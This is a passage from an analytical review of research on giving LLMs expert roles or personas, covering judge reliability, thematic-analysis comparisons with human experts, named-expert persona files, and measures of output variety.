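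Roles did better on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain when climbing stairs, than on requests for explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation. About three quarters of the questions were requests for advice. If the two types had been equally common, the shortlist method would have averaged 4.36, compared with 4.41 with no role. The near-tie in the main results therefore partly reflects the mix of questions.

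Roles also raised the average in medicine and psychology but not in the other four fields. This may be the same effect, since the medical and psychological questions were more often requests for advice, while those in the other fields tended to be requests for explanation. Someone deciding whether to add a role to a finance chatbot should consider what its users ask for as well as the subject.

The effects vary even within healthcare. The review *Prompt design in large language model health coaching chatbots* describes a study by Campos and colleagues in which prompts written from a professional's point of view generally brought answers closer to clinical guidelines, but in nutrition, prompts in a patient's style did better.

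### What the judges can establish

Qwen3.5-397B judged answers from its own model family and might have favoured them. To check this, Ji and colleagues gave three other judges 200 of that model's pairs and the same checklists. The figures are the changes each judge attributed to the role.

| Quality | Qwen3.5-397B | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +0.49 | +0.63 | +0.60 | +0.52 |
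| Expert depth | +0.35 | +0.37 | +0.28 | +0.05 |
| Factual correctness | +0.08 | +0.02 | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Consistency across turns | +0.11 | +0.12 | −0.45 | −0.40 |
| Avoiding unsupported specifics | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.20 |

The gain in completeness looks reliable. The gain in depth is still positive with Claude as judge, but close to zero. The judges' scores conflict on whether the role made answers more or less correct, which is what a user with a medical or legal question most needs to know. The sample is better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size, since Qwen's estimate for depth was +0.35 on this sample and +0.96 on the full set.

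This pattern also appears outside persona research. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 LLM judges compared about 50,000 pairs of answers on 87 separate qualities. When two judges preferred different answers overall, they still agreed 86% of the time on average about which answer had more of a given quality. Much of the disagreement about winners therefore seems to come from how judges weigh the qualities, which supports scoring each quality separately. But they agreed only 64% of the time on factual accuracy, compared with 50% expected by chance.

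Agreement among judges doesn't prove that they are right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that a specialised judging model made on HealthBench, a medical test. Three LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 56% of the time, about twice the 27.5% baseline. Four LLM judges who agree that a role improves depth therefore provide less evidence than four independent experts would.

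Judges could share some errors, such as favouring long or professional-looking answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found almost no correlation between length and verdicts in 21 judges, including the Claude Haiku 4.5 that Xiao and colleagues used. But ordinary pairs of answers differ in quality as well as length, which can hide a preference for length. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) made pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long but no better. Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini models tended to choose the longer answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one.

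Formatting had a larger effect. With the content held constant, four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with formatting such as headings and bullet points to plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, they chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human raters chose it 57% of the time on average. Xiao and colleagues noticed that roles often lead to more structured recommendations, but neither persona study adjusted its scores for formatting. Professional tone may have a similar effect. In a comparable case, two of Kassis's judges preferred a stereotype of a named expert to an answer based on sources.

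Comparisons with human raters give the judge's scores limited support. Three people applied Ji and colleagues' checklists to 100 pairs without knowing which answer came from the prompt with the role. Their agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.60 and 0.70, about the same as their agreement with one another (0.62). Raw agreement would have been higher. In Norman and colleagues' tests, for example, 85% raw agreement with human raters on MT-Bench corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. The human check shows that the judge applies a checklist much as people do, but not that an expert would approve of a high-scoring answer, because the raters used the same machine-written questions and the paper doesn't describe the raters as specialists.

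Experts can disagree widely. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar-exam answer that three human examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. Three LLM judges gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The examiner who gave it 1 did so because the answer never cited the decisive section of the law. The LLM judge that gave it 6 also noticed the omission but accepted the reasoning. We can't tell from the LLM judges' close agreement whether the omission justified such a low score.

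Polished legal writing can also hide plain errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), models that wrote judgments for a Polish legal examination often cited statutes that didn't exist or applied real ones to the wrong points. The paper warns that such texts give non-experts "a false sense of legal correctness". An expert role could make this worse if it adds specialist language without improving accuracy. In Xiao and colleagues' study, accuracy scores did not rise with any role.

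In *Comparative Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Orthodontic Patient Communication* (Allaf, Özcan and Ögüt Özuğur, 2026), five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, explained dental conditions as an orthodontist, a general dentist or an experienced patient. Three orthodontists scored the 135 answers without knowing which role had produced them, and the role made no detectable difference to the average score across five qualities. The intended reader mattered more, and answers for an engineer scored lowest. The raters agreed much more closely about terminology than about clinical accuracy. Because the main result is an average, it could hide a trade-off between depth and clarity. The study also lacked a baseline without a role, so it can't show whether all three roles helped or hurt equally.

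## Comparisons with the work of human experts

Besides rating a model's answers, experts can do the same task themselves, which lets researchers measure how closely the model's output matches theirs. If an expert role makes a model read material as a member of that profession would, the role should bring the output closer to the experts' work. Most of the evidence comes from thematic analysis, and so far it gives this idea little support. Auto-TA compared four roles with a no-role baseline, and every role produced themes slightly further from the human analysts' themes than the baseline did.

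### From interviews to similarity scores

Suppose the town council interviews people who use its footbridge (another invented example). Three of them say:

> "I go round by the road after dark."
>
> "My son slipped there in January, so now I hold his hand."
>
> "It was shut for a week and nobody told us."

An analyst might code these passages as "avoids the bridge at night", "fear of ice" and "no notice of closure", then group the codes from all the interviews into themes. They might put the first two under "Feeling unsafe on the bridge" and the third under "Not being told". A second analyst might put the first two under "Changing one's habits", which fits the passages just as well.

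To compare two lists of themes, researchers often use a program that turns each theme into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings v and w is

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The two-way version used in Auto-TA finds the closest model theme for each human theme and averages those scores. It then finds the closest human theme for each model theme, averages again, and takes the mean of the two averages. With invented scores for two human themes and three model themes, it works like this:

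| | Model theme A | Model theme B | Model theme C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human theme 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Human theme 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The best matches for the human themes are 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.60. Those for the model themes are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.47, so the two-way score is 0.53. Theme C lowers the score because no human theme resembles it, and would do so whether it was a mistake or something the human analysts had missed.

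### Four roles and nine focus groups

For Auto-TA, Yi and colleagues used transcripts of nine focus groups in which 42 parents talked about having a child with a rare heart defect. The human reference was a set of twelve themes that an earlier clinical study had drawn from these focus groups. GPT-4o agents coded the transcripts in the role of a cardiac surgeon, a qualitative researcher, a medical doctor or a psychologist. Other agents grouped the codes into themes, and a feedback agent suggested revisions.

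The table gives the average scores. Dependability is the overlap in wording between themes from repeated runs. Transferability is the overlap between themes from seven of the transcripts and themes from the other two.

| Role | Credibility (%) | Two-way cosine similarity | Levenshtein score | Dependability | Transferability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 0.132 | 0.301 | 0.400 | 0.308 |
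| Cardiac surgeon | 98.4 | 0.115 | 0.259 | 0.395 | 0.318 |
| Qualitative researcher | 97.6 | 0.107 | 0.252 | 0.397 | 0.324 |
| Medical doctor | 96.8 | 0.112 | 0.287 | 0.389 | 0.334 |
| Psychologist | 93.7 | 0.121 | 0.282 | 0.359 | 0.325 |

The big improvement is in credibility, which has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech:

credibility = 100 × (coded quotes used in at least one theme) / (all coded quotes)

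This formula doesn't use the human themes, so a high score is no evidence of agreement with experts. It isn't strong evidence of good themes either, since a single theme called "Parents' experiences" that included every quote would score 100. Yi and colleagues also describe an agent that checks whether each theme fits its quotes, but the formula doesn't use the result.

A role could also raise credibility by making an agent code fewer quotes, because it then has fewer to leave out. The paper's sample output hints at this, since the surgeon's six codes cite one quote each, while the seven from the agent without a role cite 23 in total. These are only excerpts, so the full outputs may differ less. The baseline's scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19 points across the nine transcripts, so low scores on a few transcripts may account for much of the gap.

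Cosine similarity, which does use the human themes, was lower for every role than for the agent without a role. The drops are small, between 0.011 and 0.025, and the scores vary enough between transcripts that the result can fairly be read as no clear difference, but not as an improvement. Yet Yi and colleagues conclude that roles "enhanced alignment with human-coded themes", particularly when the role matched the human analysts' expertise. They attribute the surgeon's closeness to the human themes to a cardiac expert among those analysts, but the psychologist scored higher than the surgeon on cosine similarity.

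The Levenshtein scores could still support the conclusion, depending on how one reads them. Levenshtein distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, which the researchers divide by the length of the longer text. According to a table caption, the score is a distance, so lower is better and all four roles helped. But the formula in the appendix subtracts the distance from 1, which makes the score a similarity. Higher is then better, and all four roles hurt.

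The scores are almost certainly similarities rather than distances, so the roles did worse on this measure too. A distance of 0.30 would mean that changing 30% of the characters turns a typical human theme into its closest model theme. But one of the paper's own close pairs, "Receiving support from others" and "Finding Strength in Family and Community Support", would need far more changes than that. On BLEU, a third measure that counts shared sequences of words, two roles gained 0.001 and the other two lost slightly.

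The transferability results contain a smaller error. The paper gives the psychologist's gain as 0.027, but the scores differ by 0.017, and the more detailed figures in the appendix support the smaller number. With that correction, the psychologist scores about the same as the qualitative researcher, instead of higher than every other role. Transferability compares the model's themes with one another, so it doesn't measure agreement with experts.

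The wording of the roles may explain why they didn't help. The surgeon role was instructed to code "from a surgical perspective", but most of the human themes concern what parents need from other people, such as a kind diagnosis and clinicians who take them seriously. Yi and colleagues suggest that the roles picked up valid points that the human themes don't fully represent. If so, the roles matched the reference themes less closely but added variety. That's possible, but the paper reports no human check of the extra themes. Some of the output was faulty. One of the surgeon's two closest matches to "Partnership with the care team" is a transcript fragment, "the kids on his team", which presumably scored well because it contains the word "team".

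Revision based on feedback seems more promising than role labels. Yi and colleagues report that the themes came closer to the human ones after five rounds of automated feedback. They also found that small changes in a prompt's wording could change the themes substantially, so even a real difference between two roles might disappear if the prompts were reworded.

### Training on the experts' own themes

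A later system fine-tunes some of its agents (trains them further on examples) instead of relying on role labels. In *SFT-TA*, Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used interviews from the same nine focus groups and the same twelve human themes. They collected thirty paraphrases of each of ten themes and trained GPT-4o to produce themes like these when asked for a thematic analysis. They used the other two themes to check the training. In the full system, fine-tuned agents work alongside ordinary ones, and about three rounds of revision follow.

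The cosine score here matches each human theme to its closest model theme, but not the reverse. A cardiac surgeon, a qualitative analyst and two laypeople also rated the themes without knowing which system had produced them, but only raters familiar with the interviews scored coverage. Actionability means that a theme could inform care or research.

| System | Cosine similarity | Coverage (1–5) | Actionability (1–5) |
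|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.115 | 4.00 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5 alone | 0.078 | 2.50 | 3.79 |
| Fine-tuned agents alone | 0.124 | 4.00 | 3.47 |
| Full system, fine-tuned agent for coding | 0.225 | 4.00 | 3.41 |
| Full system, fine-tuned agent for themes | 0.254 | 3.50 | 3.56 |
| Full system, fine-tuned agents for both | 0.268 | 5.00 | 4.28 |

The match more than doubled, but the system had an unfair advantage because its fine-tuned agents had been trained on paraphrases of ten of the twelve human themes it was scored against. For the human theme "The diagnosis given in a compassionate and empathic way", the system wrote "Diagnosis told with care and kindness". (The paper's table appears to have its two column headings swapped, since it lists the human themes as the system's.) The system may have found this theme in the interviews, but a model that only reproduced its training data would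 write much the same thing. The prompt also asked for exactly twelve themes, the number in the human analysis. A fair test would need interviews whose human themes played no part in the training.

It's also unclear how much of the gain came from fine-tuning. When the researchers added fine-tuned agents to two earlier systems, cosine similarity barely changed, from 0.144 to 0.143 in one and from 0.167 to 0.161 in the other. They didn't test their own full system without any fine-tuned agents, so its other parts, including the rounds of revision, could explain much of the improvement. The experiment also can't show what a role adds, because every prompt for codes or themes gave the model the role of an expert qualitative researcher.

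Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the human ratings followed the similarity scores only loosely. Of the ten systems they tested, GPT-5 had the lowest cosine similarity and the worst coverage, but its themes came second for actionability. Its low similarity score therefore reflected a real weakness, but not every quality that a clinician might care about.

### Imitating a particular researcher

A job title leaves out most of what shapes how a real analyst interprets a text. *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (Moskalewicz, Sterna and colleagues, 2026) had models imitate a specific person, co-author Anna Sterna. She was the main investigator in an earlier analysis of life-story interviews with 24 hospital patients with the disorder, which disrupts a person's emotions, relationships and sense of self. The persona described her ten years as a psychotherapist, her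 specialism and her theoretical outlook.

GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus each received this persona, a published review by the same research group, textbook instructions for thematic analysis and the interviews, which were in Polish and ran to about 150,000 words. Each model analysed the interviews three times, listed the flaws in its attempts and combined the best parts into a final set of themes.

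Two experts from the original study, who knew which analyses came from models, then compared the themes with their own. They counted how many human themes each model had covered, even if it spread the content over several themes of its own. They also calculated the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of themes two lists share divided by the number of distinct themes in both:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

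| | Human analysts | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themes | 12 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Words | 2,031 | 220 | 681 | 412 |
| Human themes covered | n/a | 0% | 42% | 58% |
| Jaccard coefficient | n/a | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Mean expert rating (1–5) | 4.56 | 2.65 | 4.21 | 3.68 |

GPT-4o scores very poorly in one row and only slightly below the others in the next, and the theme counts explain the difference. Its coefficient of 0.21 corresponds to 3 shared themes out of 14 distinct ones, and Claude's 0.28 to 5 out of 18. Three of GPT-4o's five themes therefore resembled a human theme, a larger share than Claude's five of eleven, although none captured a human theme in full. With only five themes, GPT-4o could not have scored above 5/12, or 0.42. A single overlap figure from a study like this is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many themes each side produced.

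For the expert ratings, two outside specialists read all the interviews and scored the four analyses on eight criteria, such as coherence and grounding in the data. They believed they were comparing four methods of analysis and didn't know models were involved. Gemini's average score did not differ significantly from that of the human analysis. When the specialists later had to guess which analyses came from AI, they thought both Gemini's and the human one were unlikely to be AI-generated.

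The figures published by Moskalewicz and colleagues do not fully support their claim that Gemini is indistinguishable from humans under blind rating. The averages combine scores from the two blind specialists with scores from the two original experts, who rated their own work alongside the models'. Each analysis therefore has 32 scores from only four people, too few to show that two analyses are equally good.

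Claude covered more of the human themes than Gemini, but the experts rated it lower. Style may be part of the reason. A separate embedding model for writing style gave Gemini's themes a similarity of 0.949 to the human ones, by far the highest of the three models. In meaning, the models' themes were about as similar to the human themes (0.518 on average) as to one another (0.529). These figures aren't comparable with Auto-TA's 0.13, because they come from a different embedding model and average over all pairs of themes instead of the best matches.

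The study had no run without a persona, so its results don't show what the persona contributed. Moskalewicz and colleagues conclude that a description of a person is enough for a model to imitate that person's interpretations. But the models also had the raw interviews, the method and the group's own review of the disorder, and might have arrived at the same themes from those alone.

### More than one sound reading

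Each of the three models also produced a theme that the original experts had missed but judged insightful after checking it against the interviews. GPT-4o's theme was fragile moments of coherence in the patients' stories, Gemini's was a longing to be normal, and Claude's was the physical side of distress. A score based only on overlap with the experts' themes would count all three as errors.

Human analysts differ in much the same way. Armstrong and colleagues (1997), in *The Place of Interrater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, asked six researchers to find the themes in a single focus-group transcript. The six agreed closely on the basic themes, but each "packaged" them differently. In the project that produced Auto-TA's reference themes, a cardiac expert estimated that about two thirds of themes are obvious to any analyst and that the rest depend on the analyst. If so, roughly four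 of the twelve reference themes might have been different with another team. A model could match those four only by sharing the first team's outlook or by luck.

Individual analysts can also stray from an agreed reference. *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues, 2025) compared models' and human coders' labels for single sentences with a gold standard. On short sentences, the models tended to be closer to the standard than the humans, who often read too much into simple statements. On complex sentences, the human codes received higher ratings than the models' codes. A coder's distance from the reference is therefore a poor guide to skill unless the difficulty of the material is known.

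Some methodologists object to agreement scores in open-ended qualitative work. According to the University of Huddersfield's guide *Quality and reflexivity*, such statistics assume, at least implicitly, that one way of coding can be objectively judged best. The assumption is safer when analysts apply a fixed list of codes, which makes the task more like a test with an answer key. In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, Borchers and colleagues (2025) tested personas on a task of this kind, coding passages of dialogue, and found that mixing neutral, assertive and empathetic agents brought no robust gain in accuracy. Those personas are temperaments rather than professions, so the result is only indirect evidence about expert roles.

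Matching a model's themes against a human reference is still useful, particularly for finding what the model left out, but interpreting the score requires knowing how closely human experts agree with each other. If two expert teams analysed the same interviews independently and their themes had a Jaccard coefficient of 0.30, a model that scored 0.28 against either team would be doing about as well as a second group of experts. If the two teams scored 0.80, the same 0.28 would be a poor result. Auto-TA, SFT-TA and the borderline personality study each had only one human set of themes, so their scores can't be compared with the agreement between experts.

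Researchers can improve on this by having several experts agree on the reference, as Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026) did in *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*. This reduces the influence of any one analyst, though a consensus may drop an unusual theme that one of them could have defended. Researchers can also judge unmatched themes on their merits. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Tools With Human Coding*, a study of Australian news and social media posts about COVID-19, scored a model's themes on how well they matched human themes and how reasonable they were. Of 20 themes, 13 matched well and 7 only partly, but the researchers rated all 20 "very reasonable", so a match score alone would have undervalued the 7 partial matches.

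### Files about named experts

When a persona represents a real person, that person's published work gives a firmer basis for judging at least some answers. Kassis used such work to test mimeo, the tool that compiles a file from an expert's essays, talks and interviews. The four experts were the AI researchers and engineers Andrej Karpathy, Richard Sutton, Kaiming He and Jeff Dean. Kassis ran the same agent, on Claude Sonnet 5, with no persona, a one-line persona, a profile that another model had written from memory, or the mimeo file. For questions about the experts' views, Kassis added a keyword search that gave the agent passages from the sources behind the file.

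Separate tests covered knowledge, recognisable voice and judgement. The knowledge test included 20 questions on statements that appear in only one of the collected sources. Four language models graded the answers. The middle column below shows the main grader's results, and the last column covers all four graders.

| What the agent had | Correct answers out of 20 | Answers that gave the wrong position |
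|---|---|---|
| No persona | 8 | 0 |
| One-line persona | 5 | 1–3 |
| Profile written from memory | 9 | 3–4 |
| Keyword search | 17 | 0–1 |
| mimeo file | 20 | 0 |

The file's perfect score means little because the questions came from the same source material as the file. Its lead over keyword search could also be due to chance. Nineteen of the 20 questions called for a particular phrase or quotation, so the test measured recall of wording more than understanding.

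When the agent didn't know what an expert had said, it never attributed a different view to them on these questions without a persona, but it sometimes did with a persona that had no sources behind it. Asked what Kaiming He considers the most important discovery of deep learning, the agent named residual connections, the technique he is best known for, with both unsourced personas. His documented answer is that what a network learns on one task carries over to others. Asked which kind of mental work Karpathy thinks people can delegate, the agent got his distinction backwards with both personas.

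An answer marked wrong is not always one the expert would reject. Kaiming He, for example, may well have praised residual connections elsewhere. The numbers are also small. Kassis points out that all four graders found the same pattern, but they graded the same answers, so their agreement makes the grading more trustworthy but doesn't show that the pattern would hold for other questions. Still, a user who asks a model to speak as a well-known expert has some reason to fear a confident guess where the model would have admitted ignorance without the persona.

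Files built from sources can still contain invented or wrongly sourced quotations. In eight trial runs, mimeo checked the quotations the model had extracted against their sources and rejected 13% of them. When Kassis switched the check off and rebuilt three files, 2 of their 36 quotations were invented and attributed to living people. With the check on, none were invented, but one genuine quotation still had the wrong source.

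The sources did not make the expert's voice noticeably more recognisable. On short requests for advice, judges recognised the expert at least as often with the from-memory profile as with the sourced file. On engineering tasks that came with their own code and data, judges picked the right name for the sourced file only 25% to 31% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model evidently knows enough about a famous person to produce a recognisable imitation, and the imitation is most noticeable when the agent has little else to work with.

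The 16 decision scenarios came closest to testing whether a model decides as the expert would, but the agent already did almost perfectly on them without a persona. Kassis based the scenarios on principles from the experts' work without naming the experts. In one, a 100-layer network trains badly, and the expected answer was to restructure it around residual connections, in line with Kaiming He's work, instead of tuning it further. Such principles are now standard practice in the field, so the model recommends them by default.

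## Measurements of variety

Variety can only be measured across a set of answers, whereas correctness and writing quality can be judged from a single answer. Roles usually increase variety, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the measure used, and some of the extra answers may be worthless.

### Why a model repeats itself

Language models write different texts when asked repeatedly for a metaphor about time, but most of the texts compare time to a river. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) sent this request 50 times to each of 15 models, and 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. People have made this comparison since antiquity, so some of the repetition may reflect what people write.

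Later training narrows the answers further. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released copies from each stage of training. Each version wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks. The finished reasoning version kept 38% of the variety in meaning that the model had after pretraining, and the finished chat version kept 34%. Versions that skipped instruction tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, kept 93% on average.

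The training material seems to matter as well as the method. The reasoning version lost 62% of the original variety when it learned from answers written by only two other models. The chat version, which learned from a broader mix, lost 38% at the same stage and another 23% when it trained on pairs of answers with one marked as better. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites earlier work that traces such losses to typicality bias, a preference for familiar-sounding text. One symptom is that Gemma models repeatedly name characters Elara.

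Roles might increase variety because each one changes the prompt, and therefore which answers are likely. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully restore the lost variety when using the model, but they tested switching off its written reasoning, not changing the prompt. Using several models is another option. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), which covers 23 models and 13 languages, reports an average similarity of 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models. Human answers varied more than the models' answers in every language.

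### Words, embeddings and categories

The simplest measures count repeated words and phrases. One of them, the compression ratio, divides a text's original size by its compressed size. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio means low variety. Longer texts tend to repeat more, so comparisons are unreliable unless the answers are about equally long.

Word-level measures can't detect when an idea is repeated in different words. "The bridge is slippery in winter" and "Users may lose their footing on ice" share almost no words but make the same point. Karouzos and colleagues found this pattern in story writing. After training, the reasoning version's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

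That second score uses embeddings, like the cosine scores for themes. The usual measure is the average distance between all pairs of answers:

variety = average of 1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

Embedding similarity also depends on wording. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives two examples from fitness product ideas suggested by people and a model. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37. The model's smart kettlebell and smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app.

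It's also hard to know what counts as a high similarity score. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which reported that different models converge on similar answers, treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, comparing them with answers to unrelated prompts, which typically score about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. These had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models seem to repeat ideas, but less than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggested.

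Counting distinct ideas or categories is closer to what most people mean by variety. A plain count treats an idea that appears once like one that appears fifty times, so some researchers use an effective number instead:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that express idea i. If nine answers are split evenly among three ideas, the effective number is 3. If seven answers share one idea and the other two each express a separate idea, the effective number is about 2.

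Schaeffer and colleagues show that the effective number of ideas can diverge widely from an embedding measure. They told the models to be a poet known for "startling, unexpected imagery" who avoids clichés. One embedding measure of spread more than tripled, from 13.8 to 44.8, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. Even that small rise is uncertain, because the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify also rose considerably. The persona also includes an ordinary instruction to avoid clichés, so any real gain may come from that instruction rather than from the role of poet.

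Category counts depend on how the categories are defined. If they are broad, a large set of answers soon fills them all, and further variety doesn't raise the count. Almost every answer looks new when the categories are very narrow. Sorting the answers also takes judgement, and the count doesn't measure their quality.

*Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the measures give opposite rankings. People and the model Gemma 4 31B listed unusual uses for a book, a fork and a tin can. In one condition, the model received a persona whose content words the researchers had replaced with invented ones.

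| Source of the uses | Average cosine distance | Distinct categories per valid use | Valid uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.149 | 0.74 | 81% |
| Model without a persona | 0.195 | 0.28 | 97% |
| Model with a nonsense persona | 0.235 | 0.36 | 66% |

The nonsense persona produced the most varied uses by embedding distance, even after the researchers deleted the invented words that the model had copied into its answers. People produced the least varied uses by that measure but were far ahead by category. Deng and colleagues found that one embedding measure erred in the other direction, making people's lead over the model look two to three times as large as category counts did. A study that reports only embedding distance therefore gives weak evidence that roles produce more ideas.

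### Fitness products from people and personas

Deng and colleagues asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each and ran 99 separate sessions with GPT-4o in the same way, one idea at a time. They excluded another 22 people who spent more than a tenth of their time on other screens, because they might have been consulting an AI model. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspected AI use, and abandoned a small human comparison because they thought a model had probably written most of the answers.

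There were three kinds of model session. The default sessions had no persona. The "creative" sessions each used a different innovator as its persona, mainly from the fitness industry, such as the founders of Peloton and Fitbit. The "ordinary" sessions used random descriptions from PersonaHub, a large public collection of invented people, such as a retired politician who campaigned for library funding and an award-winning ink chemist.

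A language model labelled each idea with one of nine fitness goals, one of nine psychological needs and one of ten product forms, 28 categories in total. The table gives averages for random groups of ten people or sessions. The last column gives the rate at which one person or session reached new categories over ten ideas.

| Source of ideas | Distinct categories, all ideas | Distinct combinations of three | Distinct categories, first ideas only | New categories per idea |
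|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 26.34 | 59.22 | 14.29 | 1.02 |
| Default sessions | 18.76 | 39.54 | 8.71 | 1.02 |
| Creative personas | 22.98 | 50.40 | 12.32 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary personas | 24.35 | 57.37 | 14.05 | 0.88 |

Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in the choice of tokens, was a poor substitute for personas. An increase from 1.0 to 1.5 raised the number of combinations across all 990 default ideas from 89 to 97, compared with 209 for people. At 2.0, much of the output was garbled.

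Deng and colleagues explain the results by two mechanisms. The first is *knowledge partitioning*. Each person knows a small and unusual part of what humanity knows, so a birdwatcher and a software engineer begin with different ideas. A model is trained on the pooled text of many people, and every default session starts from that same pool. The results support this account, since the first ideas from default sessions differed much less from one another than people's first ideas did. On this view, a persona directs a session to a particular region of the pool, and it doesn't matter whether the person described is creative. Famous founders often appear in the same texts, so their regions may lie closer together than those of random strangers.

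The second mechanism is *fixation*, in which early ideas constrain later ones. People and default sessions showed about the same amount of fixation. Ordinary personas increased it, presumably because the same persona, such as the ink chemist, stays in the prompt for all ten ideas.

Nearly all the creative personas came from the fitness business, while the ordinary ones came from many fields, so the result may reflect the range of fields rather than creativity. Testing famous innovators from cooking, music and shipbuilding would help separate the two. The comparison is still useful for choosing expert roles. The founders are close to matched experts for this task and the ink chemist is mismatched, so roles from outside the field may be the better choice if the aim is variety.

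Ordinary personas led creative ones by 1.37 categories with GPT-4o, but the lead fell to 0.82 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.65 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are newer. With both newer models, the two kinds of persona produced equally varied first ideas, and two ideas from creative personas differed by slightly more labels on average. The reported significance of the remaining lead is also overstated, because it comes from 100 random regroupings of the same 99 sessions, and more regroupings would shrink the p-value without any new data. A stricter test, which shuffled whole sessions between the two conditions, gave p = 0.07 for the difference in combinations with GPT-5.6 Sol.

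The benefit of having some persona seems more robust. The first ideas from ten default sessions of GPT-5.6 Sol covered 4.22 categories on average, close to the minimum of 3, which occurs when all ten ideas share the same three labels. With ordinary personas, the average was 13.05.

Deng and colleagues also tried to reduce fixation with a procedure they call chain-of-thought prompting. The model first writes ten short titles, then revises them to be bolder and more different from one another, and only then describes each product. The number of distinct combinations in all 99 GPT-4o sessions was:

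| | Without the procedure | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 89 | 162 |
| Creative personas | 164 | Not tested |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 264 |

A general request for more varied ideas increased variety about as much as using personas of 99 carefully chosen founders. When the request was combined with ordinary personas, the model produced more than the 208 combinations that people did. People who followed a similar procedure did not produce more varied ideas. Part of the model's gain may come from writing all ten ideas at once, because adding the request to personas helped less when the model wrote the ideas one at a time. The study didn't rate the ideas, so it is unknown how many of the 264 combinations include a worthwhile product.

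### Building a spread-out set of personas

If a persona works by sending the model somewhere new, a set of personas should work best when its members are far apart. Moon and colleagues tested this directly. They began with 997 short personas drawn from PersonaHub, computed an embedding for each, and expanded the pool by a kind of artificial evolution:

1. For every persona, a program calculates the distance to its nearest neighbour and how crowded its surroundings are.
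2. The program draws five personas at random and keeps the most isolated one and the one in the least crowded region as parents. It repeats this until the parents amount to 5% of the pool.
3. A language model receives written feedback on each parent's scores and rewrites the parent as a new persona.
4. The new persona enters the pool if it is valid and clearly beats its parent on both scores, or if it ranks in the best quarter of the pool on both.
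5. The program removes near-duplicates among the newcomers and starts again.

The pool grew to 1,869 personas. From these, the researchers chose the set S of five whose closest pair was as far apart as possible:

choose S to maximise the smallest d(p, q) over all pairs p, q in S

The method doesn't use the task as input, so anyone can reuse the same five personas for other requests. Moon and colleagues compared them with several alternatives at listing unusual uses for seven objects. Each condition produced 25 uses per object, and an LLM judge rated their usefulness.

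| Condition | Smallest distance between personas | Distinct categories per valid use | Usefulness (1–5) | Valid uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | n/a | 0.29 | 4.30 | 98.4% |
| Five random personas | 13.7 | 0.33 | 4.28 | 99.3% |
| Five most separated in the original pool | 21.0 | 0.36 | 4.23 | 98.6% |
| Five evolved personas | 24.4 | 0.43 | 4.08 | 98.5% |
| Five personas written for the task | 13.4 | 0.56 | 3.59 | 93.0% |
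| Detailed creativity prompt, no persona | n/a | 0.50 | 3.38 | 96.8% |
| Creativity prompt and evolved personas | 24.4 | 0.58 | 3.38 | 97.9% |

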